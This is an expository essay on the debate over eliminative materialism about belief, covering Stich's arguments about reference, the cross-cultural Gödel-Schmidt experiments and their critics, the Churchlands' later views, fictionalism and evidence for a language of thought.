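Cohnitz thinks a theory of reference could have such support. We could test it on words where everyone agrees about what exists, such as "cat", "planet" and "phlogiston". If it gave the right results for thousands of these words, we could reasonably trust it about "belief". Cohnitz also argues that these theories imply every instance of the schema, so their supporters need only show that the theories are true. Bishop answered that to run the test, we would already need another reliable way to find out what exists. He asked why we should expect a method we do not need for the easy cases to be the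 best one for the few hard cases. Cohnitz replied that our usual methods might fail in exactly those hard cases.

Cohnitz is right that the missing step could be supported. But testing theories of reference on particular words would help less than it seems. Any reasonable theory will get "cat" right, so the informative cases are words from theories that turned out to be badly wrong. If we already know that planets exist despite such errors and that phlogiston does not, we can compare beliefs with both directly. A theory of reference might make the comparison more systematic, but its conclusion could not be more certain than our judgments about the examples used to test it.

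Cohnitz also doubts that anyone had argued in the way Stich described. Stich quoted Lewis in his 1983 book, but he was explaining the theory-theory there, not defending eliminativism. This is a fair historical point, and most eliminativists never mentioned reference. But they drew a conclusion about what exists from the failings of a theory, so they still needed to explain why it follows.

### Eliminativism without a theory of reference

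Eliminativists can avoid talking about reference by using an argument of this form:

1. If anyone believes anything, they are in a state of type F.
2. Nobody is in a state of type F.
3. Therefore nobody believes anything.

One could put the argument from neural networks this way, with functionally discrete states in place of F. The argument is valid, and because it concerns beliefs rather than the word "belief", Bishop and Stich's objection does not apply to it. Its success depends on whether eliminativists can find an F for which both premises are plausible.

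Lycan later argued that every argument for eliminativism needs a philosophical principle to connect scientific findings with the claim that something does not exist, and that his point about Granny's beer applies to any such principle. Ann Wilbur MacKenzie objected that a principle of this kind could be a scientific discovery. If linguists found evidence that "S believes that p" entails "S's brain has a live turtle in it", it would follow that nobody believes anything, since nobody's brain has a live turtle in it. That argument would contain no distinctively philosophical premise.

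Lycan answered that the two premises are in tension, because the more open a principle about beliefs is to scientific refutation, the less it seems to be part of what we mean by "belief". It may be part of the meaning of "believes" that someone who believes that p will tend, other things being equal, to assert that p. But it is hard to imagine scientists discovering that nobody has such tendencies. Scientists might discover that no state of anyone's brain has the content that p. But the meaning of "S believes that p" does not involve brains, so this discovery would not show that S has no beliefs.

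Psychologists' work on concepts supports Lycan here. In his 1992 paper, Stich described research by Eleanor Rosch and others suggesting that people do not sort things into categories by checking a list of strict requirements. Emus neither fly nor sing, but people still count them as birds. Stich noted that nobody had found necessary and sufficient conditions for any everyday concept psychologists had studied. They had not yet studied the concept of belief this way, but if it is like the concepts they had studied, being functionally discrete might be typical of beliefs without being required.

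Still, a concept without strict requirements can fail to apply to anything. An animal can lack one or two typical features of birds and still be a bird, but a herring lacks too many. If neuroscientists found nothing in people even roughly like a belief, as the Churchlands predicted, we would have good reason to say that there are no beliefs, whatever theory of reference we held. So Lycan and Stich had shown that eliminativists need a much more radical discovery than a few serious errors in folk psychology, but not that eliminativism is false.

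### Deciding what to say exists

*Deconstructing the Mind* did not offer a new test to replace semantic ascent. According to the bookseller Powell's description of the book, Stich expected a pragmatic process to settle such questions, with social and political considerations playing a major role.

The word "atom" suggests how such a process might go. It comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and for a long time being indivisible was central to what people meant by it. When physicists learned to split atoms, they could have announced that atoms did not exist and renamed what they were splitting. Instead they kept the old word, which was convenient because chemists already had a successful theory that used it. On a view like Stich's, we need not suppose that a hidden fact about what "atom" refers to required them to keep it.

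To decide whether a defendant killed on purpose or by accident, courts ask what the defendant believed and wanted. If neuroscientists found that the states behind such actions differ greatly from what folk psychology describes, lawyers and many others would still have strong reasons, beyond scientific convenience, to go on calling them beliefs and desires.

If politics decided whether people have beliefs, it would only determine whether we describe the discovery as "there are no beliefs" or as "beliefs are not what we thought". The decision would not change what happens in anyone's head, so the idea is less absurd than it may seem. The view is close to Quine's view of pain. It is most plausible when scientists find something that resembles the old posit in some ways but not in others. It is less plausible for demons, which resemble nothing in modern medicine.

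In his comment on the book, which Powell's quotes, Lycan wrote that Stich found the case for eliminative materialism feeble but did not aim to vindicate the mind. Stich recalls in his *Replies to Critics* that the book left open whether a successful science could use categories such as belief and desire. His later models of the mind, built with several colleagues, include "belief boxes" and "desire boxes". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged that he had become much less of an eliminativist as he worked more closely with psychologists.

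Other philosophers accepted only parts of Stich's new position. Devitt agreed, for different reasons, that philosophers should not look to theories of reference for an answer about beliefs. Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, maintained that the right theory of reference could still help. Egan (2009) thought Stich was right to give up eliminativism but was not convinced by his reasons.

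## 2004 onwards: Experiments on reference and Stich's answers to his critics

By 1998 Stich had concluded that we could not use a theory of reference to determine whether beliefs exist. He then joined three other philosophers in asking how anyone could know which theory of reference is right. Philosophers had tested these theories against their own intuitions about imaginary cases, and few had checked whether other people shared those intuitions.

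### Gödel and Schmidt in New Jersey and Hong Kong

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) ran the check on students in the United States and Hong Kong. They adapted their main story from Kripke. The only thing John has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, a man called Schmidt did the work, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who discovered the theorem or the person who took the credit for it.

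On the description theory, John is talking about Schmidt, because Schmidt fits the only description John has. On the causal-historical theory, he is talking about Gödel, because his use of the name traces back to Gödel. Kripke found the second answer obvious, and so did nearly all philosophers, including most of his opponents.

The experimenters suspected that East Asians might answer differently. Richard Nisbett, whose insomnia experiment Stich had used in 1983, and other psychologists had found differences between East Asians and Westerners in perception, memory and reasoning. In some studies, East Asians relied more on similarity when classifying things, and Westerners relied more on causes.

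The participants were 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, which teaches in English. Each read two stories like Gödel's and two like Jonah's, all in English. A causal-historical answer scored 1 and the other answer scored 0, so each pair of stories gave a total between 0 and 2. The average totals were as follows:

| Stories | Rutgers students | Hong Kong students |
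|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah | 1.23 | 1.32 |

In the Gödel stories, about 57% of the American answers and 32% of the Hong Kong answers fitted the causal-historical theory. An earlier pilot study found a wider gap, with average scores out of 2 of 1.42 for the Americans and 0.65 for the Hong Kong group. In the Jonah stories, the groups did not differ significantly.

Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers have no right to assume that everyone shares their intuitions about reference. They wrote that counting only philosophers' careful, reflective intuitions, without an argument for doing so, "smacks of narcissism in the extreme". They also found much disagreement within each group. They admitted that they had not shown that a different interest in causes explained the gap between the two groups, and that the groups might have understood the question differently.

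The Jonah stories are closer to the dispute about beliefs. In one of them, German students learn that Attila was a merciless king who founded their country. The legend actually grew out of the life of a gentle nobleman called Raditra, but it preserves no true facts about him. Nothing fits the students' description of Attila, just as nothing would fit the folk description of beliefs if eliminativists are right. The experiment found no difference between the cultures for these stories, but at least a third of the answers in each group conflicted with the causal-historical theory. In Stich's abandoned survey about atoms and genes, people also disagreed about what the terms of a mistaken theory refer to.

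### Twenty years of repeats and objections

Critics objected that the question "Who is John talking about?" is ambiguous. Kripke had observed that someone who mistakes Jones for Smith and says "Smith is raking the leaves" in one sense refers to Jones, although the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. Theories of reference are about what the name refers to, not whom the speaker has in mind. A student could agree with Kripke about the name "Gödel" and still answer that John is talking about Schmidt, because John has in mind whoever proved the theorem.

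Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, suggested that a better test is whether people take their statements back. For example, a woman whose only description of Aristotle is "the author of *The Republic*" might find a logical mistake in that book, say "Aristotle makes a mistake here," and then learn that Plato wrote it. If the description theory is true of her, she should insist that her sentence was literally true, since "Aristotle" meant the book's author, whereas she should withdraw it if the causal-historical theory is true of her.

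Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found in 2011 that the ambiguity did affect Western answers, but the cultural difference remained. Toorman and Haukioja recount in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* that most later studies seemed to reproduce the original result, and that one reportedly found the difference already in children. Many critics were still unconvinced in 2016, according to *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions*. Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues published the first meta-analysis, *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, in 2020, covering 13 studies with 4,691 participants. They noted that the effect had varied considerably within and between studies, and that nobody had convincingly explained when to expect it.

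Other critics thought experimenters should study how people use names, not what they think about reference. Devitt and Porot (2018) did this in *The Reference of Proper Names* by asking people to produce sentences containing the names. They reported that the results counted "decisively" against classical description theories. They also asked people to judge sentences true or false. One story concerned Tsu Ch'ung Chih, an astronomer famous for a discovery he had stolen. Anyone who uses his name for whoever made the discovery should deny that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar, but 81% of the Western participants who judged this sentence said it was true.

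Toorman and Haukioja doubt that any of these stories measure reference. Readers of a story that describes Gödel as a thief may simply repeat what they read. They may also come to associate the name with the description "the man who stole the proof", in which case the description theory predicts the same answer as its rival. To test this, Toorman and Haukioja wrote matching stories about tools and games, because they thought it plausible that a tool's function or a game's rules determine what the word for it refers to. In one story, students hear that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments really measure the spectrum of light.

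Many people gave the supposedly causal-historical answer here too, and agreed that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light. In a larger experiment with 1,193 British participants, 74% gave the causal-historical answer to the original Gödel story and 49% gave it to the version about a tool. Toorman and Haukioja argue that if the causal-historical theory is false of words for tools, such answers are not evidence that it is true of names.

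This may go too far. A gap of 25 percentage points suggests that answers to the Gödel story depend on something specific to names, and Putnam thought that words for artefacts, such as "pencil", could also refer causally. But the result does mean we can't treat the percentage of causal-historical answers as the percentage of people whose words refer that way. The experiments are much stronger evidence of differences in how people answer these questions than of differences in how their words refer.

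### If people disagree about reference

In *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), Mallon, Machery and colleagues concluded from their original experiment that philosophers should stop using theories of reference to reach conclusions about other subjects. Their leading example was eliminativism, and they found similar arguments in debates about whether races exist and whether science makes progress. Bishop and Stich had attacked the step from "'belief' refers to nothing" to "there are no beliefs". Mallon and colleagues granted that step and argued that, if intuitions vary, nobody can justify the theory of reference that the eliminativist argument starts from.

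They considered several ways a philosopher could respond to the variation. One could give up on theories of reference, but then no argument can use them as premises. One could choose a theory for its attractive consequences, for instance because it implies that beliefs exist, but then the theory gives those consequences no independent support. Or one could accept referential pluralism, the view that the same word refers in different ways for people with different intuitions.

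Suppose that folk psychology is badly wrong, that Ann's intuitions about "belief" fit the description theory, and that Ben's fit the causal-historical theory. According to a pluralist, if Ann says "There are no beliefs" and Ben says "There are beliefs", both speak truly. They do not contradict each other, any more than someone in New York who says "It's noon" contradicts someone in Paris who says "It's not noon". On this view, Churchland and Fodor disagreed about beliefs only if they had the same intuitions about reference.

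It would be very hard to find out whether they did. One would have to question each of them about a huge number of cases, and their official theories would be a poor guide. Nearly all philosophers accepted description theories before Kripke, but many would probably have given his answer about Gödel if someone had asked them in 1931. So if pluralism were true, we would have no idea when people who seem to disagree, about beliefs or anything else, really do disagree. Mallon and colleagues considered this absurd and rejected pluralism.

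Ichikawa and colleagues objected that the argument exaggerates the importance of the Gödel story. Kripke had relied first on ordinary cases. Most people who use the name "Feynman" can say only that he was a famous physicist. That description fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well, yet they still refer to Feynman. No experiment had found that cultures disagree about this. Kripke also accepted that descriptions fix the reference of a few names, such as "Jack the Ripper", and used the Gödel story only to argue that such names are very rare. If he was wrong about Gödel, then such names are just more common than he thought.

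Ichikawa and colleagues also questioned whether pluralism would make communication so difficult. They imagined a city where "Gödel" refers to Gödel through a causal chain in some districts and through a description in others. A visitor who reads "Gödel lived here" on a plaque can understand it without knowing which district he is in. In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich replied that most of these criticisms did not address their concerns.

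The objection is a good defence of the causal-historical theory of names, but it helps less in arguments about beliefs. The plaque is easy to understand because "Gödel" refers to the same man in every district. If folk psychology is badly wrong, "belief" refers to something on one theory and to nothing on the other, so it matters which theory applies. However, Machery and colleagues had tested only people's names, so they had no direct evidence about how intuitions vary for a word like "belief".

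Mark Pinder argues in *The explication defence of arguments from reference* that most replies leave the main problem unsolved, because they don't explain what entitles a philosopher to assume a particular theory of reference. He proposes using Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing an unclear concept with a more precise one that suits one's purposes. An eliminativist could adopt a precise concept of reference this way, but would then have to persuade critics to adopt it too. Whether we should say that beliefs exist would depend partly on which concept of reference is more useful, which is close to Stich's view in 1996.

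### Devitt and the clear cases

In *Stich and His Critics*, a collection edited by Dominic Murphy and Michael Bishop, several critics questioned Stich's retreat. In *On determining what there isn't*, Devitt (2009) agreed with Stich that we should ask directly whether beliefs exist, without first asking about the word "belief". But he saw nothing mysterious about reference and thought we could investigate it like any other relation.

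Devitt's method starts from clear cases. "Cat" refers to cats and not dogs, and "Jemima" refers to Jemima and not Fido. Theorists look for what these cases have in common, then try to show that this relation is useful to science. Ordinary speakers are good enough judges to supply the first examples, but theorists may later overrule them, as biologists did when they decided that whales are not fish.

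Stich found this sensible and initially appealing, but thought it failed in the cases philosophers most needed it for. Both main theories imply that "cat" refers to cats, so to choose between them Devitt would need cases where they disagree, such as Gödel's. The 2004 experiment suggested that people from different cultures judge those cases differently.

This reply overlooks cases like Feynman's. People who know nothing distinctive about Feynman clearly still refer to him, but simple description theories imply that they don't. So Devitt could make some progress without appealing to the case of Gödel and Schmidt.

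Stich had a better objection, which was that Devitt had not said how to find out which kind of reference a disputed word has. Devitt suspected that reference is more than one relation. He thought that descriptions fix what "bachelor" and "vixen" refer to, while causal chains do so for many other words. But "phlogiston" arguably refers to oxygen if it works like the causal words, and to nothing if it works like "bachelor". Stich compared reference to jade, which mineralogists discovered is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. That discovery causes no trouble, because a laboratory can test any stone that jewellers disagree about.

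Devitt could answer that it depends on how people introduced the word, and that chemists introduced "phlogiston" by a description. But nobody knows how our ancestors introduced words for belief, and Sellars's story about Jones is only a myth. Stich's objection therefore succeeds for the word that interested him most. It doesn't undermine Devitt's position on eliminativism, because Devitt never wanted to settle that question with a theory of reference.

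In 1996 Stich had doubted that any science makes real explanatory use of reference. Devitt objected that linguists do, because they explain the meanings of sentences by the conditions under which those sentences would be true. Stich now conceded that the matter was "contested and complex", but added that even if linguists did use such a relation, someone would still have to show that it satisfies the schema from his paper with Bishop. He was inclined to accept the deflationary view of reference.

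### Jackson and thinking in silence

Jackson defended the approach that Stich and Devitt both rejected. He accepted that there are many relations between words and things, each suited to some purpose. But he thought that one of them must be right for questions about what exists, and he offered a criterion for choosing it.

He took his picture of language from John Locke, Paul Grice and David Lewis. On this picture, people start with thoughts that represent how things are, and develop a shared code of sounds and marks to make these thoughts public. If you tell me that there is a cat in the garden, I learn what you think about the garden because we both know the code. A word's reference is a key part of this code. So, roughly, the right reference relation for questions about existence is the one that lets the code convey our thoughts.

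Stich answered that he could go through the eliminativist's argument in his head. He had often sat quietly, supposed that beliefs are the posits of a seriously mistaken theory, and wondered whether to conclude that there are no beliefs or that beliefs differ from what people think. A theory of how public language conveys thoughts doesn't help him decide, because he isn't conveying anything to anyone.

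One might object that he is still thinking in English, so a theory of what English words refer to also applies to his thoughts. Stich agreed that nobody could think such thoughts without the words of some natural language, but he pointed out that Jackson couldn't use this defence. On Jackson's account, words get their reference from the thoughts they convey, so the explanation would be circular if those thoughts got their content from words.

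Stich's answer works against Jackson's proposal as it stands. Jackson could add a theory of how thoughts get their content, but philosophers disagree about that as much as they do about how words get theirs. He would have to decide whether a thought about beliefs is about whatever fits the thinker's description or about whatever is at the other end of a causal chain, and the original problem would return. Jackson's account also assumes that people have beliefs, which they use language to express. An eliminativist who accepted it would already have conceded that there are beliefs, so it can't be a neutral way of deciding whether there are any.

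### Content in scientific psychology

Besides arguing that beliefs do not exist, Stich had argued in 1983 that scientific psychologists should not classify mental states by their ordinary content. By 1996 he considered this an open question, but had not explained why. Egan invited him to explain, and argued that content has an important role in psychology for the very reasons Stich had once given against it. Stich replied that he had learned from her that an argument can be a "tour de force", as she had called his, without succeeding.

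Egan agreed with Stich that the laws of a computational theory should not mention content. Such a theory describes a mechanism in abstract, mathematical terms. A theory of vision, for example, might describe part of the brain as taking in an array of values and computing where they change most sharply. To explain how this helps anyone see, a psychologist has to add that the values represent brightness and that sharp changes usually mark the edges of objects. On Egan's account, content connects the mathematics with the ability psychologists set out to explain.

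Stich answered that this notion of content may differ from the everyday one, as the philosopher Robert Cummins had argued about computational theories in general. Egan said that a state in the visual system represents whatever feature of the surroundings it keeps track of. Mrs. T's memory loss would have made little or no difference to what her visual states kept track of, so a theorist would have described them the same way before and during her illness. Yet Stich thought that she had lost her belief about McKinley. He could therefore accept that computational psychologists need some notion of content and still deny that they need the everyday one.

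Egan has since clarified her own position in her 2025 book. According to Mace and Roskies's *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she accepts that there are real inner states that carry representations, but treats their content pragmatically. She denies that representation is a substantive relation, in folk psychology as well as in science. On this view, the usefulness of content in psychology does not prove that mental states have content in any deeper sense.

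Stich found another of Egan's points harder to answer. She observed that some psychologists do not build computational theories and openly use beliefs and desires in their explanations. Stich thought her examples were poor. One was attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, which he said was no longer flourishing. The other was research on what infants expect of moving objects, where it is controversial to say that the infants have beliefs.

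But Stich supplied better examples. Social psychologists had discovered surprising things about the mental shortcuts by which people form beliefs and preferences. Developmental and clinical psychologists were studying how children come to understand other people's minds, and why autistic children have difficulty with this. Stich described this work as "up to its ears in talk of beliefs and desires". In 1983 he had known little of this research, much of which had not yet begun, and had "rather naïvely" assumed that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. He now saw no reason to expect that. He counted these fields as scientific psychology and concluded that ordinary content does seem to have a role in it.

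Some of Stich's examples support this better than others. Psychologists can study how children come to attribute beliefs without assuming that the attributions are true, just as anthropologists can study how children learn about ghosts. Research on mental shortcuts is better evidence, because the psychologists themselves explain people's choices by what those people believe. Stich noted that philosophers had analysed how computational theories work but had hardly looked at social or developmental psychology. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that closer study would show that these fields also use a special notion of content.

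The concession left Stich with a puzzle, because if his 1983 account was right, the vagueness of everyday content and its dependence on the observer should have been a serious obstacle to these sciences. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested a possible solution. Scientists often work with simplified models that resemble the real system only in some respects, without always specifying which. Stich thought that psychologists might use beliefs and desires in this way, and that the looseness he had once criticised might even help them.

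Stich also considered that he might have been wrong about everyday content. He had based his account on what he and a handful of colleagues and graduate students would say about cases like Mrs. T's. After years of experiments on intuitions, he no longer thought that a small group of mostly white, Western and male academics was a good guide to how everyone else ascribes beliefs. If ordinary people have a narrower notion of belief, as Hewson's experiments suggested, psychologists may never have faced some of the difficulties he had expected.

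## Since the 1990s: What became of eliminativism about human belief

By the time Stich conceded that scientific psychologists seem to need ordinary beliefs, Paul Churchland was one of the few philosophers who still claimed that beliefs do not exist. Alexander Rosenberg defends the broader thesis that nothing in the brain has content, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that most of the inner states psychologists call representations have no content. Others who share the eliminativists' doubts make weaker claims. Some say that scientists should drop the category of belief, and others that talk of beliefs is a kind of metaphor.

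### What the Churchlands came to say

Paul Churchland first softened his eliminativism on matters other than belief. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, McCauley (1993) found that he had relaxed his position at various points. Churchland seemed to accept that the qualities of sensation are brain states, and he wanted neuroscientists to help transform the theory of knowledge rather than abolish it. But he was still unsympathetic to folk psychology. More than a decade later, he reaffirmed his commitment to eliminative materialism in Urbanomic's interview *Demons Get Out*.

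Paul Churchland's later books mostly develop a replacement for belief. *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), reviewed in The Brains Blog's *Paul Churchland's Neurophilosophy*, explains content in terms of maps in the brain. It also argues that one can accept reliabilism, the theory that knowledge must come from a reliable process, without accepting propositional attitudes. This at least begins to answer Lynne Rudder Baker, who had objected that eliminativists could not say what makes it reasonable to accept a theory.

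*Plato's Camera* (2012) gives the fullest version of Churchland's account. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Churchland holds that a brain gains its basic knowledge of the world as the connections between its neurons slowly change in strength. The result, as Philosophy News explains, is a map with many dimensions that represents how things resemble and differ from one another.

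Maps have an advantage over lists of sentences. Anyone can read off a road map of Europe that Lyon is nearer to Geneva than Paris is, along with countless similar facts, even though no single mark on the map represents that fact. So a brain that used maps would not have to store endless sentences about distances. The need to store so many sentences was one of Patricia Churchland's objections to the idea of sentences in the head. But maps may not be an alternative to beliefs, since someone who carries such a map in their head and uses it to plan a journey surely believes that Lyon is nearer. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already compared beliefs to maps by which we steer in 1929.

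Patricia Churchland described the view she shared with her husband in milder terms. She told Mölder (2015), in *Neuroscience is relevant for philosophy*, that eliminativism had been "a sort of a prediction" that some everyday concepts of mental states might change, as those of folk physics had. She said they had never expected consciousness, goals, fear or anger to disappear. She wished they had never used the word "eliminate", and she no longer called herself an eliminative materialist because everybody misunderstood the term. She said that how much of the folk theory would change had always been an open question for them, and still was.

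She had some reason to complain, since the abstract of an interview by van Dijck, Zwijnenberg and ten Hooven, in *Interview*, presents the couple as holding that belief, hope and love are constructions of the imagination. Tümkaya made a similar but subtler complaint about Ramsey's account in 2026.

But Patricia Churchland made an exception for belief. She said it had been the real motivation for eliminative materialism, whose main point was her husband's idea that belief should give way to a kind of representation that does not depend on language. At the time, she recalled, most philosophers took it as obvious that a belief is a brain state related to a particular sentence. Yet rats know a great deal about where things are, and they have no sentences. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when it is in one place, and again when it rests and rehearses a route through that place. She concluded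 that the rat's knowledge is more like a map than a sentence.

So "revision" describes her later view of folk psychology as a whole, but "elimination" is still a fair word for what she and her husband expected to happen to belief. Her recollection also makes their early position sound milder than it was. In his 1981 article, Paul Churchland predicted that neuroscientists would displace both the principles and the ontology of folk psychology, and he argued against desires as well as beliefs. In 2015 Patricia Churchland thought the notion of a goal was "very robust" and unlikely to change much. This was a substantial concession, because a goal is very close to a desire. If Jay has the goal of avoiding Sally, half of the everyday explanation of why he stayed home is correct.

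The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the middle position revisionary materialism. Its supporters, such as John Bickle, expect folk psychology to fall somewhere between complete reduction and complete elimination, as many flawed theories have.

### Emotions, concepts and weeds

Patricia Churchland did expect some concepts to change, including self-control. Waiting for a larger reward and cancelling an action already begun depend on overlapping but different brain circuits, and some rats that are very good at waiting are poor at cancelling. A neuroscientist might therefore stop treating self-control as one ability, though nobody would infer that it does not exist.

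This would be a case of kind dissolution. Botanists similarly have no use for the category of weeds, because they can infer almost nothing about how a plant grows from the fact that it is a weed.

Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is a category of this sort. Some emotions, such as sudden fear, are automatic responses with an evolutionary basis. Others, such as jealousy and shame, depend much more on what a person thinks about their situation, and still others are products of a particular culture. Griffiths thought that very different mechanisms almost certainly produce these states. If so, we may learn nothing about shame from a discovery about sudden fear, and psychologists who look for a general theory of emotion are wasting their time.

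Edouard Machery made a similar argument about concepts, which psychologists define as the knowledge people use to sort and reason about things. Someone's knowledge of dogs may include a prototype (what dogs are typically like), exemplars (memories of particular dogs), and a small theory of why dogs behave as they do. Psychologists had long disagreed about which of these a concept is. Machery thought they should stop using the word "concept" and study each kind of knowledge separately.

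Both arguments depend on a disputed view of what makes a category scientific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that if psychologists had to abandon every category whose members vary this much, they would also have to abandon the categories of memory and inference.

Machery called his position "scientific eliminativism", but William Ramsey objected in 2021 that positions of this kind are not forms of eliminative materialism. Doctors no longer use the word "consumption", but patients who had it really were ill, with what we now call tuberculosis. Ramsey thought that calling a change of labels "elimination" would bring back the confusion over Rorty's account of sensations. He proposed the name "kind dissolutionism" instead.

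Ramsey is right, and the difference affects what evidence each side needs. Psychologists would have to find several kinds of state with little in common to dissolve the category of belief, but they would have to find nothing even roughly like a belief to show that there are none.

Stich's official thesis in 1983 was that serious psychologists should not use the category of belief, so he was arguing that it should be dissolved. The category covers a great variety of states, such as a rat's knowledge of the way home, a toddler's idea of where a toy is and a physicist's acceptance of an equation, which probably take different forms in the brain. But this variety is not enough reason to dissolve the category. People who believe a bridge is closed tend to take another route, whether they remember a sentence from the news or a cross on a map. If enough generalisations like this hold across the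 different forms, psychologists have a good reason to keep the category.

### Belief talk as make-believe

Mental fictionalists think eliminativists have misunderstood what people are doing when they talk about beliefs. Eliminativists compare saying that Jay believes something to saying that a demon possesses him, which is false. Fictionalists think it is more like saying that he has a broken heart, which people don't mean literally, so examining his heart couldn't refute it.

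Adam Toon defended this view in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He argues that we speak as if people had representations inside them in order to pick out patterns in their behaviour. He builds on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, which explains how a pretence can convey facts. For example, one can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by saying that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, even though Italy isn't a boot. Similarly, "Jay believes that Sally will be at the party" could tell us something true about how Jay will behave even if there is no such belief in his head.

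Dennett also thought that belief talk picks out patterns in behaviour, but he and Toon disagree about what the words literally mean. Dennett held that a belief need not be anything more than such a pattern, so the sentence about Jay can be literally true. Toon thinks the sentence would be literally true only if Jay had the right representation inside him. They could make the same predictions about Jay, so we have to decide between them by looking at how speakers understand their own words.

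That evidence counts against Toon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who argues that her client can't have acted on the alleged beliefs and desires, because such states aren't real and never cause anything. Most of us would find this absurd. A fictionalist might answer that the lawyer is taking a metaphor literally, like an accountant who denies that a company is bleeding money because companies have no blood. But people who say that a company is bleeding money know they are using a metaphor, and hardly anyone thinks that talk of belief is metaphorical. Fictionalists therefore have to suppose that people can pretend without realising it.

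There is also a new form of the self-refutation objection. A child who pretends that a doll is crying seems to represent it as crying while knowing that it isn't. If mental representations are a fiction, it is hard to see how anyone could pretend anything. Toon's preliminary answer is that pretence is a social practice governed by norms, so one can describe it without mentioning inner states. The encyclopedia's author doubts that a purely behavioural account could distinguish people who ascribe beliefs as a fiction from people who ascribe them literally.

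The parody about vital spirit helps Toon somewhat. Nobody disputes that children play with dolls, but the critic merely assumes that only mental representations could explain how they do so. Still, Toon needs to explain pretence more urgently than Churchland needed to explain assertion, because Toon uses pretence to explain belief talk. A more modest fictionalist could treat only beliefs as fictions and accept that pretence relies on other representations in the brain. Egan's 2025 book is more modest still, taking a pragmatic view only of the content of inner states.

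### Evidence for sentences in the head

Meanwhile, some philosophers have revived the theory that the Churchlands most wanted to refute. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the case for Fodor's language of thought has grown stronger over the past half century. They list six properties that make a representation like a sentence. A representation need not have all six, but they expect the properties to occur together:

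- It has separate parts. In "That is a pink square object", one can delete "square" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same marks show both the colour and the shape.
- Its parts stay the same when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies a predicate to a subject, and the result is true or false.
- It can include logical terms such as "not", "or" and "if".
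- The mind can use it in inferences automatically, without the help of a natural language.
- It can represent an abstract category, such as bottles, without representing any particular shape or colour.

One example is a test of reasoning by elimination. An experimenter hides one reward in one of two cups and another in one of two other cups, then shows that one of the four is empty. Anyone who can reason "it is in A or B, and it is not in A, so it is in B" will choose the other cup in that pair, because it is the only one certain to contain a reward.

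The test uses four cups because an animal could pass a two-cup version without using logic. It might treat each cup as a possible hiding place and ignore the one that turns out to be empty. With four cups, this strategy leaves three possible hiding places, so the animal would choose the certain one only 33% of the time. In 2019 Irene Pepperberg and colleagues gave a modified version of the test to Griffin, an African grey parrot. Griffin chose the cup with the cashew on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children.

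However, Griffin could have succeeded by tracking probabilities. Each cup starts with a one-half probability of holding a reward. When cup A turns out to be empty, the probability for B rises to 1, while the other two stay at one half. In 2009 Michael Rescorla had proposed a similar explanation for a dog that seems to reason by elimination, in which the dog attaches probabilities to map-like representations and needs no inner word for "or".

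There is also some evidence from babies that creatures without language think in an inner code, although it is open to other interpretations. Patricia Churchland had seen no evidence of this. When adults work out by elimination which of two objects is in a cup, their pupils widen and their eyes dart to the object that is still hidden. In 2018, Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve-month-olds.

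In another experiment, more directly relevant to belief, Kurdi and Dunham (2021, *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*) studied how 3,928 people formed opinions of imaginary characters. A participant might read "If you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere" and then see either a blue square or a grey blob. Someone who reasons should come to like Ibbonif only after seeing the blue square, whereas someone who merely associates names with nearby words should come to like him in both cases, because his name appears with "sincere" in both.

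Kurdi and Dunham asked people directly what they thought of the characters and also used indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort names together with pleasant and unpleasant words. Both kinds of measure followed what people had inferred, even when they had reasoned badly. For example, some people who saw the grey blob wrongly concluded that Ibbonif was not sincere, and their indirect evaluations reflected the mistake.

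Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe related experiments in which a single statement about a group had a larger effect on people's indirect evaluations than 37 pairings of the group with pleasant or unpleasant things. Kurdi and Banaji (2019) report this advantage for tests given immediately after learning, in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*.

These findings weaken Stich's 1983 argument that speech and action may draw on separate stores of information. In Kurdi and Dunham's experiments, the same inference affected both what people said and how quickly they responded. A new conclusion might enter two stores at once, so this does not prove that there is only one. But we would not expect an inference to affect unreflective responses if they came from a system that can only associate.

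Critics of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues objected above all to the word "best". Showing that a theory is the best requires comparing it with its rivals on the same data, and some critics thought that *The best game in town* did this for only one study, of how people learn new concepts. In that study, people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. In 2016, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues compared several computer models with the people's performance. Models with built-in counterparts of words like "and", "or", "not" and "every" matched it best, and models that relied on similarity to remembered examples did poorly.

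For the other experiments, these critics said, the article shows only that one can interpret the results in terms of inner sentences. Other critics accepted sentence-like models as useful simplifications of processes that do not fully fit them. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) titled their reply *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, a more modest claim than "best". They had never said that all thinking uses sentences, and they accept that minds also use images and associations.

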